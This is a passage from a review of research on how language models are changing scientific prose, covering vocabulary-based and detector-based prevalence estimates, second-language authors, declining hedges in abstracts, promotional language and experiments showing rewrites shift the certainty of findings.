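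They blame longer papers. The median main text in their collection grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025. A word that appears on average once in 5,000 words will appear at least once in about 59% of papers of the earlier length and 72% of papers of the later one, even if authors use it at the same rate. The extrapolated trend should already include steady growth in length, so only a departure from that trend would distort the estimate. But almost every astronomy paper contains "observed" or "galaxy", and the estimator divides by the small share of papers expected to contain neither. If the trend predicts 98% and the actual figure is 99%, the formula gives (99 − 98) / (100 − 98), or 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues' rule against overly broad word sets might have excluded this set.

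Saad and Ting also moved from their own model to the word-presence method one assumption at a time. They used a faster calculation that gives results 13 points too high, so they started from 67% instead of 54%. Holding the excess constant over the years lowered the estimate to 56%, and flattening the background then raised it to 61%. Counting only whether a marker word appears lowered it to 47%, the largest single change.

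Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for 255-word passages partly avoid these problems, because a passage is the same length in 2018 and 2025 even if the papers have become longer.

| Period | Whole paper | 255-word passage from anywhere in the paper | 255-word passage from the Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19% | 7% | 10% |
| 2024 | 52% | 21% | 35% |
| 2025 | 77% | 36% | 57% |
| December 2025 | 89% | 40% | 68% |

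The estimates for passages rise about as steeply as those for whole papers, so longer papers cannot be the reason for the trend. If a model touched 68% of randomly chosen Discussion passages, it touched the Discussion in at least 68% of papers, so paper length can account for at most 21 points of the 89% estimate for whole papers. It probably accounts for much less, since the whole-paper estimate also includes papers in which a model touched only another section. The passage estimates share the other weakness, because they rely on the same kind of straight line from 2018–2022.

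Abstracts are also short, and they are a poor stand-in for the rest of a paper. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that marker words are about twice as frequent in abstracts as in the body, and that this was equally true before LLMs. Abstracts summarise and emphasise, so they tend to contain more of these words whoever writes them. When Saad and Ting ran their model on the abstracts of the same astronomy papers, they got 75% for 2025, with an interval from 59% to 91%. That is compatible with the range from the full texts, but an abstract has too little text to support a much stronger conclusion.

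### Can vocabulary measure use at all?

Topaz and Bahl object to such estimates in a 2026 letter to *PNAS*, "Lexical change is not a calibrated measure of LLM prevalence or its determinants". They criticize the study by Siler, also in *PNAS*, that produced the figure of 57% for 2025 across four publishers. Siler scored articles by how often they used 228 marker words, then compared regions, universities, publishers and fields. Topaz and Bahl also object to inferring the causes of adoption from changes in vocabulary.

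As Kobak and colleagues pointed out, some authors may be better than others at deleting odd words, so a difference in marker words between two universities might come from different editing habits.

The title of Siler's reply in the same issue describes the finding as "a post-2022 lexical shift in academic prose". Lee, whose work depends on the same inference, concedes the main point. He keeps the lower bound of 33.0% as his headline figure for Korean abstracts in 2026 and treats anything higher as a scenario. If authors had models draft their abstracts the way his prompts did, the counts imply that 77–97% of abstracts went through a model. If authors had models rewrite their drafts, the estimate from the two most telling words is 66–90%.

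Researchers who calibrated against text they generated themselves have reached conflicting estimates before. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies that estimated LLM use in the same computer science abstracts from early 2024, each with its own model-written reference text. One estimated 35% and the other 18%.

Saad and Ting's disclosed papers are a better reference, because real astronomers wrote them with their own choice of tools and prompts. But the authors of these 392 papers chose to disclose, and almost all said they used the model for grammar, clarity or language editing. Authors who used a model without disclosing it may have used it differently. If disclosing authors use marker words at twice the rate of these other users, the 2025 estimate rises by 22 points, because it takes more assisted papers to explain the same counts. If they use them at half the rate, it falls by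 4 points. The second case looks more likely, since authors seem more willing to disclose proofreading than drafting, and drafting leaves more markers.

Estimates based on vocabulary miss AI use that doesn't change the prose, however well they are calibrated. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* finds practically no vocabulary effect in mathematics, yet more than a third of the mathematics papers that De Bie read describe using AI for the mathematics itself.

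### Detectors in economics

Detectors seem to avoid the background problem, because they score each passage against examples of human and LLM writing and need no trend line. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, ran the commercial detector Pangram on economics papers from arXiv and from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US organisation that circulates working papers. Richard She had tried the same detector on biomedical papers. Pangram flagged almost none of the economics papers from 2022. The share then rose, mostly from 2025 on, until almost 50% of the arXiv papers and roughly 25% of the NBER papers had at least one 300-word window that it classified as AI-written. Pangram gave Goldsmith-Pinkham $5,000 in credits for the work.

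To build such a detector, a company takes passages that people wrote before LLMs and has a model write a counterpart to each one. Goldsmith-Pinkham's example prompt gives the model a paper's title, the section and the first 60 words of a passage, and asks for about 550 more words in the same style. The company trains a classifier on these pairs, runs it on new human text, adds the passages it got wrong to the training data and trains it again. Pangram also sets its threshold high to avoid falsely accusing people, so it misses some AI text.

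Pangram's published error rates are low. Goldsmith-Pinkham cites a 2025 test by Jabarian and Imas on writing from before 2020, in which Pangram was one of the few detectors with a low rate of false alarms. In She's test, it flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of at most about 0.3%. Other detectors have done worse, and Lee cites evidence that they are unreliable on edited text and biased against people who write English as a second language.

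Small errors add up when one flagged window is enough to count a paper. An economics paper of 12,000 words has about 40 windows. If a detector wrongly flagged one human window in a thousand, it would flag about 4% of human papers, and at one in a hundred it would flag a third. The near-zero result for 2022 means that Pangram's error rate per window is well below one in a hundred, so false alarms of the kind seen in old papers can't explain 50%, or even 25%.

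Missed cases are harder to count. The training pairs contain passages that a model wrote from a short opening, which differ from an author's paragraph after a model was asked to fix the English. The economics figures therefore probably leave out most light editing, as She's figure for biomedical journals does. The low error rates were also all measured on old prose. Nobody has a large collection of 2026 papers that certainly had no LLM help, so if economists have started to write a little more like ChatGPT on their own, the false-alarm rate for today's papers is higher than the 2022 rate by an unknown amount.

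## Authors who write in a second language

People who write English as a second language have the best reasons to use a chatbot, because international journals publish mostly in English and a chatbot can translate or copy-edit their papers. They are also the authors whose work AI detectors are most likely to wrongly flag as AI-generated. The concern is that chatbots will give everyone the same prose, and perhaps eventually the same ideas.

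### What writing in English costs

*The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities. The results appeared in July 2023, so the answers mostly describe papers from before ChatGPT. Among researchers with one English-language paper, non-native speakers spent 30% to 51% longer than native speakers on writing a first draft. Between 36% and 38% of them said a journal had rejected one of their papers because of its English, compared with 14% of native speakers. About 43% of non-native speakers, and 3% of native speakers, said journals often or always asked them to improve the English during revision. The extra writing time disappeared later in people's careers.

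These are authors' own accounts of why a journal turned them down, and an editor who dislikes a paper may find it easier to blame the grammar. *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers*, a survey of Colombian biologists, found a similar figure (43.5% reported rejection or revisions over grammar or style) but included no native speakers for comparison. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, cite a 2020 experiment that avoids both problems. Reviewers rated the same scientific content lower when the English sounded non-native. The experiment covered only abstracts, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues call its evidence preliminary.

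Help with English used to depend on money. In the survey by Amano and colleagues, Japanese researchers tended to pay professional editors, while researchers from Bangladesh and Nepal mostly neither paid for help nor got it as a favour. A chatbot gives ecologists in Nepal roughly the help that ecologists in Japan were already buying. Few people thought that hiring a copy-editor compromised a paper, and it is hard to see why using a model for the same job would. This is the best argument for AI writing assistance, and it is strongest for grammar and translation, where the author already knows what the paper should say.

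### Who uses the models most

Holzwarth and colleagues estimated LLM use in 2025 for the 20 countries with the most papers in their biomedical collection, assigning each paper to a country by its first author's institution. The table shows the estimates for some of these countries.

| Country of first author | Papers with a marker word, 2022 | Papers with a marker word, 2025 | Estimated LLM use, 2025 | Standard error (points) |
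|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 72% | 96% | 85% | 2 |
| China | 75% | 97% | 82% | 2 |
| Spain | 86% | 97% | 70% | 7 |
| Japan | 68% | 86% | 55% | 4 |
| Germany | 90% | 96% | 53% | 4 |
| USA | 93% | 97% | 39% | 5 |
| France | 88% | 93% | 33% | 11 |
| UK | 91% | 95% | 28% | 7 |
| All mainly English-speaking countries | 92% | 96% | 37% | 3 |
| All other countries | 79% | 95% | 72% | 2 |

Holzwarth and colleagues used the same 251 marker words for every country, so some of the estimates may be too low. The list also works less well for English-speaking countries, where 92% of papers already contained at least one of the words in 2022. An error of one percentage point in the trend line would change the 37% estimate to about 25% or 46%, but would move the 72% estimate by only about two points. There would still be a gap between the two groups, but the order of France, the UK and the US does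 not mean much.

The gap is smaller when measured by sentence. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, applied the mixture method of Liang and colleagues to the Introductions and Discussions of 2.06 million biomedical papers accepted between 2021 and 2024. The estimated share of AI-written sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% for non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% for English-speaking ones. The starting figures predate ChatGPT and are presumably noise, so the rises (15.5 and 11.4 points) matter more than the levels. Liu and colleagues count a country as English-speaking if 20% of its people speak English, a looser rule than Holzwarth and colleagues' grouping by native language.

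Country differences in AI use follow English proficiency fairly closely. Between 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, the average share of AI-assisted text rose by 3.5 points in papers from the Netherlands and 10.2 points in papers from China. Use also grew faster among corresponding authors who were junior, less cited or at lower-ranked institutions. An institution's country is only a rough guide to its authors' first languages, since a Chinese postdoc in Manchester is counted under the UK. This probably makes the difference between native and second-language writers look smaller than it is.

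A tool that saves writing time should raise output most for the people who write most slowly. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared authors' preprint output before and after their first abstract with signs of LLM use, using similar non-users as a control. Output rose by 43% on arXiv and 89% on the biology server bioRxiv for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24% to 46%, depending on the server, for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. People who post more papers have more chances to be flagged as LLM users, so part of the gain may exist because higher output led to flagging, rather than because LLM use raised output. Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not identified a cause.

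### Converging on one kind of English

The table also shows that the two groups' vocabularies have converged. In 2022, marker words appeared in 79% of papers from countries where English is not the main language and in 92% of papers from countries where it is. By 2025, the shares were 95% and 96%. Many of the markers are uncommon words, such as "exacerbating" and "invaluable", which second-language authors seldom used before they used AI writing tools.

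A share cannot go above 100%, though, so a 13-point gap has to shrink once both groups are close to that limit. The figures show that second-language authors' papers have gained this vocabulary, but not whether the papers now read alike.

*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, to measure how similar the titles and abstracts of 5.65 million papers with an author in a non-English-speaking country were to those of US papers from the same field and year. Relative to other papers in the same journal and year, papers with LLM-associated words became more similar to the US papers, by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024. The increase was largest for single-country teams whose language is distant from English, and for lower-impact journals.

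The change is small, about a tenth of the standard deviation between papers. The comparison is also shaky because a paper was labeled AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained just one listed word. Papers labeled this way in 2021, before ChatGPT, were by authors who happened to like the word, but many of those in 2024 were by authors who had used a model, so the two groups are different kinds of paper. When Filimonovic and colleagues required two listed words, the convergence appeared only in 2024.

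All the comparisons of published papers so far are correlations, because authors decided for themselves whether to use a model. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, also ran an experiment to test the causal effect of polishing. They had ChatGPT polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese researchers had published in 2020. The words became longer and denser and the sentences simpler, and other models and prompts had the same effect. This matches the change they found in 2024 across 21.36 million real abstracts, which was larger for Chinese authors than for British and American ones. Polishing moved abstracts by native speakers in the same direction, but much of the original difference between the two groups remained.

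Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, asked whether a classifier can still recognise an author's native language (L1). They trained two open models on 1,600 abstracts by authors from eight language groups, counting British and American English separately, and tested them on 1,200 computational linguistics abstracts from three periods. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

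| Classifier | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 72% | 63% | 59% |

Most of the drop came before ChatGPT. For both classifiers, the fall after 2015 is statistically significant but the further fall after 2022 is not. Utami and Sasano point to neural machine translation, which Google released in 2016. Japanese authors became much harder to recognise, and the classifiers often mistook British authors for Americans. Chinese authors stayed about as easy to recognise, possibly because many of them use Chinese models, although Utami and Sasano have no evidence of which tools these authors used.

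There are only 50 abstracts per language and period, and the language labels are guessed from names and institutions. Topics also changed between periods, which could matter a lot in a field where people often study their own language. For example, the topic of a paper on Japanese word segmentation can reveal the author's first language, however the paper is written.

In the second half of their study, Utami and Sasano held the topic fixed by having models rewrite the same abstracts, with prompts ranging from light proofreading to a full fluency edit, and ran the classifiers again. On abstracts from before 2016, the Qwen classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell from 0.73 to 0.46 after GPT-4o's rewrites and to 0.37 after Gemma's. Rewriting therefore removed more traces of the author's language than the published literature has lost so far. Real authors rewrite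 selectively, and Utami and Sasano treat their result as an upper bound.

### Korean authors writing in Korean

If language barriers were the only reason authors used AI, they would have little reason to change how they write in their own language. Lee studied 398,296 Korean-language abstracts from 2,282 journals, published between 2018 and August 2026. Korean verbs take many endings, so counting the strings between spaces, as researchers do for English, would treat one verb as dozens of different words. Lee therefore reduced each word to its dictionary form, fitted a trend to 2018–2022 and compared later years with it.

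The wording of the Korean abstracts began to shift in late 2024, about a year after that of the English abstracts of the same articles, and levelled off in mid-2026. By then 시사하다 ("suggest, imply") appeared in 21.4% of abstracts, compared with an expected 5.3%, and 단순하다 ("mere") in 12.3%, compared with an expected 1.1%. Plain expressions declined, and 알아보다 ("look into") fell to about a quarter of its expected frequency. As in English, some words that had become more common have already declined, such as 기여하다 ("contribute"), which fell from 11.9% of abstracts in 2025 to 7.8% in 2026.

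Lee tested whether the new words spread because Korean journals had moved to subjects that call for them. When he kept only the words that three language-model annotators all classed as style, his lower bound on LLM use for 2026 fell from 33.0% to 14.7%, though a shorter list would catch fewer abstracts anyway. When he matched each 2026 abstract with the most similar earlier one from the same journal, the lower bound was 34.1%. He also checked whether authors were having English drafts translated into Korean. The typical marks of translated Korean became rarer as the new words spread, and the shift also appears, more weakly, in articles whose English abstract has no marker words.

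A smaller set of Vietnamese abstracts shows similar words rising later and by less. Lee cannot tell a model's sentence from one by a person who has picked up the style, so his result is also a correlation. But most of these authors were presumably writing in their first language, so the extra work of writing in English would not explain any use they made of a model.

### From uniform prose to uniform ideas

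Uniform English would be a small drawback compared with wider access if the ideas in papers stayed as varied as before, but there is little evidence on whether they have. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, used a classifier to sort 69,209 health-informatics papers into three groups: papers from before ChatGPT, later papers without signs of LLM help, and later papers with such signs. Papers with signs of LLM help each covered fewer topics, and their titles and abstracts were closer to the centre of those topics. Their first authors were more often based outside English-speaking countries, and their teams more often spanned continents. These papers were not consistently cited more or less than the others over equal periods after publication.

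These findings are correlational, and the classifier may have distorted them. Detectors tend to flag second-language prose too readily, and if this one does, some of the wider geographic spread comes from misclassification. The narrower topic spread could also come from wording alone, since an abstract full of stock phrases will look typical of its field even when its idea is unusual.

Feng and colleagues found that AI-assisted papers cited more work, on a wider range of topics, and Kusumegi and colleagues found that LLM adopters cited more books and slightly newer, less famous papers. These findings make it harder to argue that models have narrowed what people think about, but they don't prove broader thinking, because an author may barely have read a reference that a model suggested.

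Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, found that the total vocabulary of arXiv abstracts grew faster after 2023, and that the most common words changed more from year to year. This is evidence against the idea that the vocabulary of scientific English is simply shrinking. However, new technical terms can expand a collection's vocabulary even while its authors' sentences become more alike.

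The gain in access currently looks larger than the loss of variety, but part of that gain could be temporary. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a better chance of publication among unassisted preprints and a worse one among assisted preprints. If editors can no longer treat good prose as a sign of quality, they may rely more on an author's reputation and institution, which would hurt many of the people the models had helped.

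Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 submissions to a 2026 machine-learning conference in both more and less native-like English, all of it grammatical. Six LLM reviewers gave the two versions nearly the same scores. Confidence affected their scores much more, with confident versions getting the higher score 1.3 to 7 times as often as tentative ones. The tentative versions had about nine times as many hedges as the originals, and only two of the six reviewers favored the confident versions over the originals. This suggests that heavy hedging lowers scores more than bold wording raises them.

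Hedging is also one of the harder skills in a second language. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Hyland and Milton, which found that native and second-language writers differ in the range and precision with which they express certainty. An author who relies on a model for English probably relies on it for hedges too, and may be less likely to notice when it changes "indicates" to "demonstrates".

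## Machine-learning abstracts: fewer hedges since ChatGPT

Hedges have become rarer in machine-learning abstracts since late 2022, as we would expect if language models make scientific claims firmer. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) counted ten common hedges in papers from four AI conferences and found them 22.8% less often in papers submitted after ChatGPT came out. They think AI writing assistance is the likely reason. It is probably part of the reason, but hedges had been becoming rarer in at least one leading journal for 25 years before ChatGPT, and the evidence from engineering and medicine is mixed.

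### The SciZoom count

Jang and colleagues built SciZoom to test how well models summarise papers, and counting hedges was a secondary use. It contains 44,946 papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from the leading machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, and from EMNLP, which covers language processing. Of these, 16,754 are classed as before ChatGPT's release and 28,192 as after. ICLR 2023 is in the earlier group because its authors submitted their papers in September 2022.

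Jang and colleagues found that hedges fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive verbs barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25. They counted ten hedges, based on Hyland's work: "may", "might", "could", "possibly", "potentially", "suggest", "indicate", "appear", "seem" and "likely". The seven assertive verbs, counted for comparison, were "demonstrate", "achieve", "outperform", "prove", "show", "establish" and "confirm".

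These abstracts contained few hedges in either period. They average 177 words both before and after ChatGPT, so there was about one listed hedge for every three abstracts before it and one for every four after. The difference has a p-value below 10⁻⁶³, but with this many papers even a small difference would have a very low p-value. If someone drew one abstract at random from each period, the older one would have the higher hedge rate about 54% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% if there were no difference.

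Jang and colleagues argue that if research norms had changed, assertive verbs would have risen as hedges fell. Only the hedges changed, which they take as a sign that language models remove caution without adding confidence. The pattern fits this explanation, since a model that turns "the method may generalise to new tasks" into "the method generalises to new tasks" removes a hedge and adds no assertive verb. But an author who needs to cut a word could make the same edit.

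The flat verb count is weaker evidence than it looks because of which verbs are on the list. "Achieve" and "outperform" mostly report benchmark scores, so they are a poor guide to how sure authors are. "Reveal" is missing, although the phrase "analysis reveals that" became 3.8 times as common in the later abstracts. The hedge list omits "often", which also limits a claim. "Existing methods often" appears in 10 of the earlier abstracts and 174 of the later ones, about a tenfold increase in rate. If an author replaces "existing methods may fail" with "existing methods often fail", the count falls by one hedge, although the claim is still limited and concerns other people's work.

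Counting certainty words may also be a poor way to find exaggeration. *RIGOURATE* (2026) scores scientific claims by how far they go beyond the evidence in their own paper. At every score, most claims used confident language and few expressed uncertainty. Verbs such as "show" and "demonstrate" were slightly less common in the more overstated claims.

### How much of the fall could models explain?

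If models caused the whole 22.8% fall in listed hedges, its size should roughly equal the share of text they rewrote multiplied by the share of hedges they removed from that text. At Liang and colleagues' rate for computer science abstracts, 22.5% of sentences, models would have had to delete practically every listed hedge from the sentences they rewrote. Even at 35%, the higher of the two conflicting estimates for early 2024, they would have had to delete about two thirds.

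Machine-learning researchers probably use language models more than other computer scientists do, and Liang and colleagues did not count light editing, so the true share of model-edited text could be higher. Even so, something besides direct rewriting probably contributed to the drop in hedges.

A change in the mix of papers may explain part of the fall in hedges. SciZoom has 3,783 papers from ICLR 2023 but only 2,258 from ICLR 2024, although the conference was growing. It also has 2,212 papers from ICLR 2020, which accepted fewer than 700. The earlier ICLR papers therefore seem to include rejected submissions, while the later ones look like accepted papers only. If rejected papers hedge more, this difference accounts for part of ICLR's 20.7% fall. It can't explain the whole result, because hedges also fell by 31.1% at NeurIPS, where the numbers have no such break. ICML and EMNLP appear only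 in the later period, so they can't be used to measure a change.

Papers also grew from an average of 9,441 words to 13,940, while abstracts stayed the same length. Authors now have to summarize papers nearly 50% longer in the same 177 words, and "may" and "potentially" are easy words to cut. Competition for reviewers' attention could also lead authors to hedge less. The collection has 2,751 NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 5,286 from 2025. Topics changed as well, with much of the field moving to work on language models. Jang and colleagues did not control for topic or paper length and leave both to future work.

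### Hedges before ChatGPT

SciZoom gives only one average for the earlier papers and one for the later ones, so it can't show whether hedging began to fall in late 2022 or was already falling. In at least one journal, it had been falling for a long time. *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing* (Yao, Wei and Wang, 2023) tracked about 50 hedging terms in 2,652 research articles published in *Science* between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The rate of these terms dropped from 115.8 to 67.42 per 10,000 words, or about 42%. Yao and colleagues suggest that dropping hedges is a subtle way to promote research, because it makes findings sound better without boastful words.

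The trend in *Science* may not carry over to machine-learning abstracts, which are a different kind of text, and the journal also publishes unusually striking results. If it did, it would account for only 5 or 6 points of the 23 in the SciZoom result, because hedging in *Science* fell by a little over 2% a year and the two groups of SciZoom papers are about two and a half years apart on average.

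Promotional words became more common over the same period. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* examined 901,717 abstracts of successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and identified 139 adjectives used as hype, such as "novel", "critical" and "innovative". The share of abstracts containing at least one of them rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. Adjectives overall did not become more frequent, so applicants were replacing plain adjectives with grander ones.

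Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, checked 2.4 million journal abstracts from NIH-funded research and found that 133 of 139 hype adjectives had become more common between 1985 and 2020. The increases tracked those in grant applications, which suggests that scientists start using promotional language when they apply for funding and continue when they publish. The trend was less uniform in orthopaedic surgery. *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* found that the share of abstracts with a hype adjective rose from 67.0% to 92.5% over the same years, but 40 of the 139 adjectives became rarer.

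These studies weaken the argument that a change in norms would have made assertive verbs more common and hedges less common. Scientists were already using fewer hedges in *Science* and more hype in biomedicine, and none of the studies shows that verbs like "prove" and "confirm" had to become more common at the same time.

### Checking the trend in other fields

A better test compares hedging after 2022 with what the earlier trend predicted. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, did this with the abstracts of 638,937 preprints from the medical server medRxiv and the artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology areas of arXiv. They fitted a line to the months before November 2022 and estimated how much its slope changed afterwards. The hedging trend turned downward in all three arXiv areas but upward in medRxiv. The use of words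 expressing certainty accelerated in statistics and medicine but showed no clear change in artificial intelligence, which is consistent with the flat verb use in SciZoom.

The researchers also tested false starting dates. Earlier dates often picked up existing drift, but November 2022 gave the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons of selected features. This timing suggests a link to ChatGPT but doesn't prove one. The upward turn in medicine is harder to interpret because medRxiv opened in June 2019, so its trend before ChatGPT comes mostly from the pandemic.

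Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, used a similar method on 1.84 million articles, about two thirds of them with usable abstracts, from 256 engineering journals. Between March 2023 and December 2025, qualifying words such as "may" were 13.0% rarer in abstracts than the 2015–2022 trend predicted, and emphatic words such as "clearly" and "substantially" were 20.1% more common. But four formal words that Cokyasar chose as controls, including "moreover" and "vital", were also rarer than predicted, by 15.6%. The drop in hedges is therefore not obviously larger than the drop in words that were expected to follow their trend, although language models may have affected "moreover" too.

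Cokyasar then sampled the full text of 12,866 articles from the same journals and found no decline in hedges in the body of the papers.

| Study | Texts | Comparison | Hedges | Words of certainty or emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | *Science* articles | 1997 and 2021 | −42% | not counted |
| Jang and colleagues | machine-learning abstracts | before and after ChatGPT | −22.8% | −0.4% |
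| Cokyasar | engineering abstracts | after ChatGPT, against earlier trend | −13.0% | +20.1% |
| Cokyasar | engineering article bodies | before and after ChatGPT | +2.1% (no clear change) | +16.5% |
| Hubarava and Ineichen | arXiv AI abstracts | slope before and after ChatGPT | turned downward | no clear change |
| Hubarava and Ineichen | medRxiv abstracts | slope before and after ChatGPT | turned upward | turned upward |

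The word lists differ from study to study, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The engineering list, for instance, counts "significantly" as emphatic even when it refers to a statistical test. The studies show fewer hedges since ChatGPT in the abstracts of the more technical fields, but not across science as a whole. Engineering is the only one of these fields with a full-text count, and there the text after the abstract contains about as many hedges as before.

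### More hype

The largest study of promotional language, *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025), analysed the abstracts of 17 million journal papers published between 2000 and 2024 in 23 fields, which cover nearly all research. It counted the same 139 hype terms as the NIH studies and divided by the length of the abstract, so that longer abstracts would not score higher. Hype rose steadily in all 23 fields, and faster from 2023. Business had the most hype for most of the period, but computer science has overtaken it.

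To connect this with AI, Cunningham and colleagues scored each abstract by counting the 300 words that were most over-represented in a set of AI-generated abstracts compared with human-written ones. They then compared the top and bottom quarters of recent papers on this score in computer science, mathematics, medicine and physics. The top quarter had about 30% more hype. The gap ranged from 0.31 standard deviations in mathematics to 0.51 in medicine, so the two groups overlap a lot.

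The method may produce some of the 30% gap. The hype list includes "innovative", "comprehensive" and "robust", which Cokyasar also uses as signs of LLM writing, so an author who likes such words could score high on both measures. Cunningham and colleagues report the comparison only for recent papers. Running it on papers from 2015 would show how much of the gap exists without LLMs. Until someone does that, the 30% is better read as an upper limit on what LLMs add.

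Hype also differs from claim strength. An abstract can call its method "novel" and "comprehensive" and still say that it "may" help patients, and the "may" matters more than the adjectives to someone deciding whether to rely on the result. One finding from the study may help explain why SciZoom's assertive verbs stayed flat. "Show" is among the ten words most typical of the human-written abstracts in the training set. If models replace "show" with a fancier verb that is missing from the SciZoom list, the count can stay level even though the sentences are as firm as before or firmer.

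### How the new style reads

Cunningham and colleagues also found that papers with a strong AI signal scored 25–50% lower on the Flesch readability formula, which penalizes long words and sentences. Readers seem to judge readability differently. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026), 20 researchers in natural language processing compared 200 passages from older papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had improved, using prompts that scientists said they used. Each researcher saw 20 pairs and rated which version better fitted statements about clarity, authenticity, trustworthiness and excitement.

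| Quality | Average preference for the GPT-3.5 version (scale −2 to 2) | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 (not statistically significant) | 0.10 |

The readers found the rewritten passages clearer, slightly more exciting and about equally trustworthy. In interviews afterwards, five of them were mostly negative about LLM writing, even though the ratings as a whole had favoured it. The preferences are small, and Miletić and Falk picked the pairs from the 300 in which the two versions differed most, so lighter edits would probably matter less. The readers also didn't have the evidence behind the passages, so they could easily have trusted a firmer claim without knowing whether the evidence supported it.

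The other half of the study offers a way to separate style from topic, which SciZoom lacks. Miletić and Falk compared 20,259 papers from the language-processing field's main archive, published from 2020 to 2022, with 17,501 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. They then had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, which kept the topic the same, and checked which of the changes between the two periods also appeared in the rewrites. Changes in general vocabulary often appeared, such as "utilize" becoming more common relative to "use". Changes in technical terms almost never did, because they came from the field adopting new methods.

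Twenty-four features of style, such as word length and punctuation, explained 29% of the variation between the originals and the rewrites but only 5.6% of the variation between the two periods. Real papers had moved in a similar direction to the rewrites on many features, but much less far. Nobody has yet run this check on SciZoom's abstracts to see whether a model asked to polish them removes "may" often enough to explain the drop in hedging.

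### AI systems that read only the abstract

Fewer hedges in abstracts matter more when readers can't see the rest of the paper, as is the case for many AI systems when the full text is behind a paywall. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, tested whether abstracts mislead a model about how sure the authors are. He had GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, rate from 1 to 10 how strongly articles from eight MDPI journals claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The model gave all three scores for 14,149 articles.

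In six of the eight journals, the weakest claim appeared in the discussion. The strongest was sometimes in the conclusion and sometimes in the abstract, as in *Healthcare* and *Molecules*. The general humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections. Thelwall concludes that outside the humanities and social sciences, a model relying on abstracts would convey too much confidence.

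The result makes sense, since the discussion is where authors explain what could be wrong. It also fits the engineering data, in which hedges became rarer in abstracts but not in the body. But Thelwall did not test whether a model given only the abstract writes a bolder summary than one given the full paper. His model had the whole article and rated all three sections at once. He also didn't compare papers from before and after LLMs, so his comparison doesn't show whether LLMs widened the gap between abstracts and discussions or authors had always written that way.

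Wording affects how AI models judge scientific claims. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, gave 11 open models claims from papers, each with a figure or table that supported or contradicted it, and had another model reword the claims. Fixing the grammar had little effect. Making a claim more cautious raised all 11 models' estimated probability that it was supported, by about 2 to 9 percentage points, even when the figure contradicted it. Making true claims sound more convincing to reviewers lowered that probability in 6 of the 11.

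A careful reader should respond in much the same way, since "roughly 30%" is easier to support than "30%". The final verdicts hardly changed, because the models' confidence in their answers was usually high either way. But these models were given the evidence, and a missing "may" could matter more to a system that has only the abstract.

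## Rewriting experiments: how models change the certainty of a finding

Hedges have become rarer in the abstracts of some technical fields, and rewriting experiments can test whether models tend to remove them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had language models rewrite scientific findings, radiology reports and whole abstracts, then measured whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. The models often changed the certainty, usually raising it, though most changes were slight. When rewriting findings as news, however, the largest GPT model tested lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it.

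### Measuring certainty distortion

Certainty distortion is a change in how certain a text sounds after a rewrite that was meant to preserve its meaning. Write c(x) for the certainty of a text x, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an original x_o and a model's rewrite x_M, the shift is:

δ = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds firmer, and a negative δ means it sounds more tentative. The distortion rate is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero, and it can be split into upward and downward shifts. If a model rewrites 100 sentences and makes 30 firmer and 20 more tentative, the rate is 50% and the ratio of upward to downward shifts is 1.5. The rate ignores the size of each shift, so a small change of verb counts as much as a change from "may" to "is".

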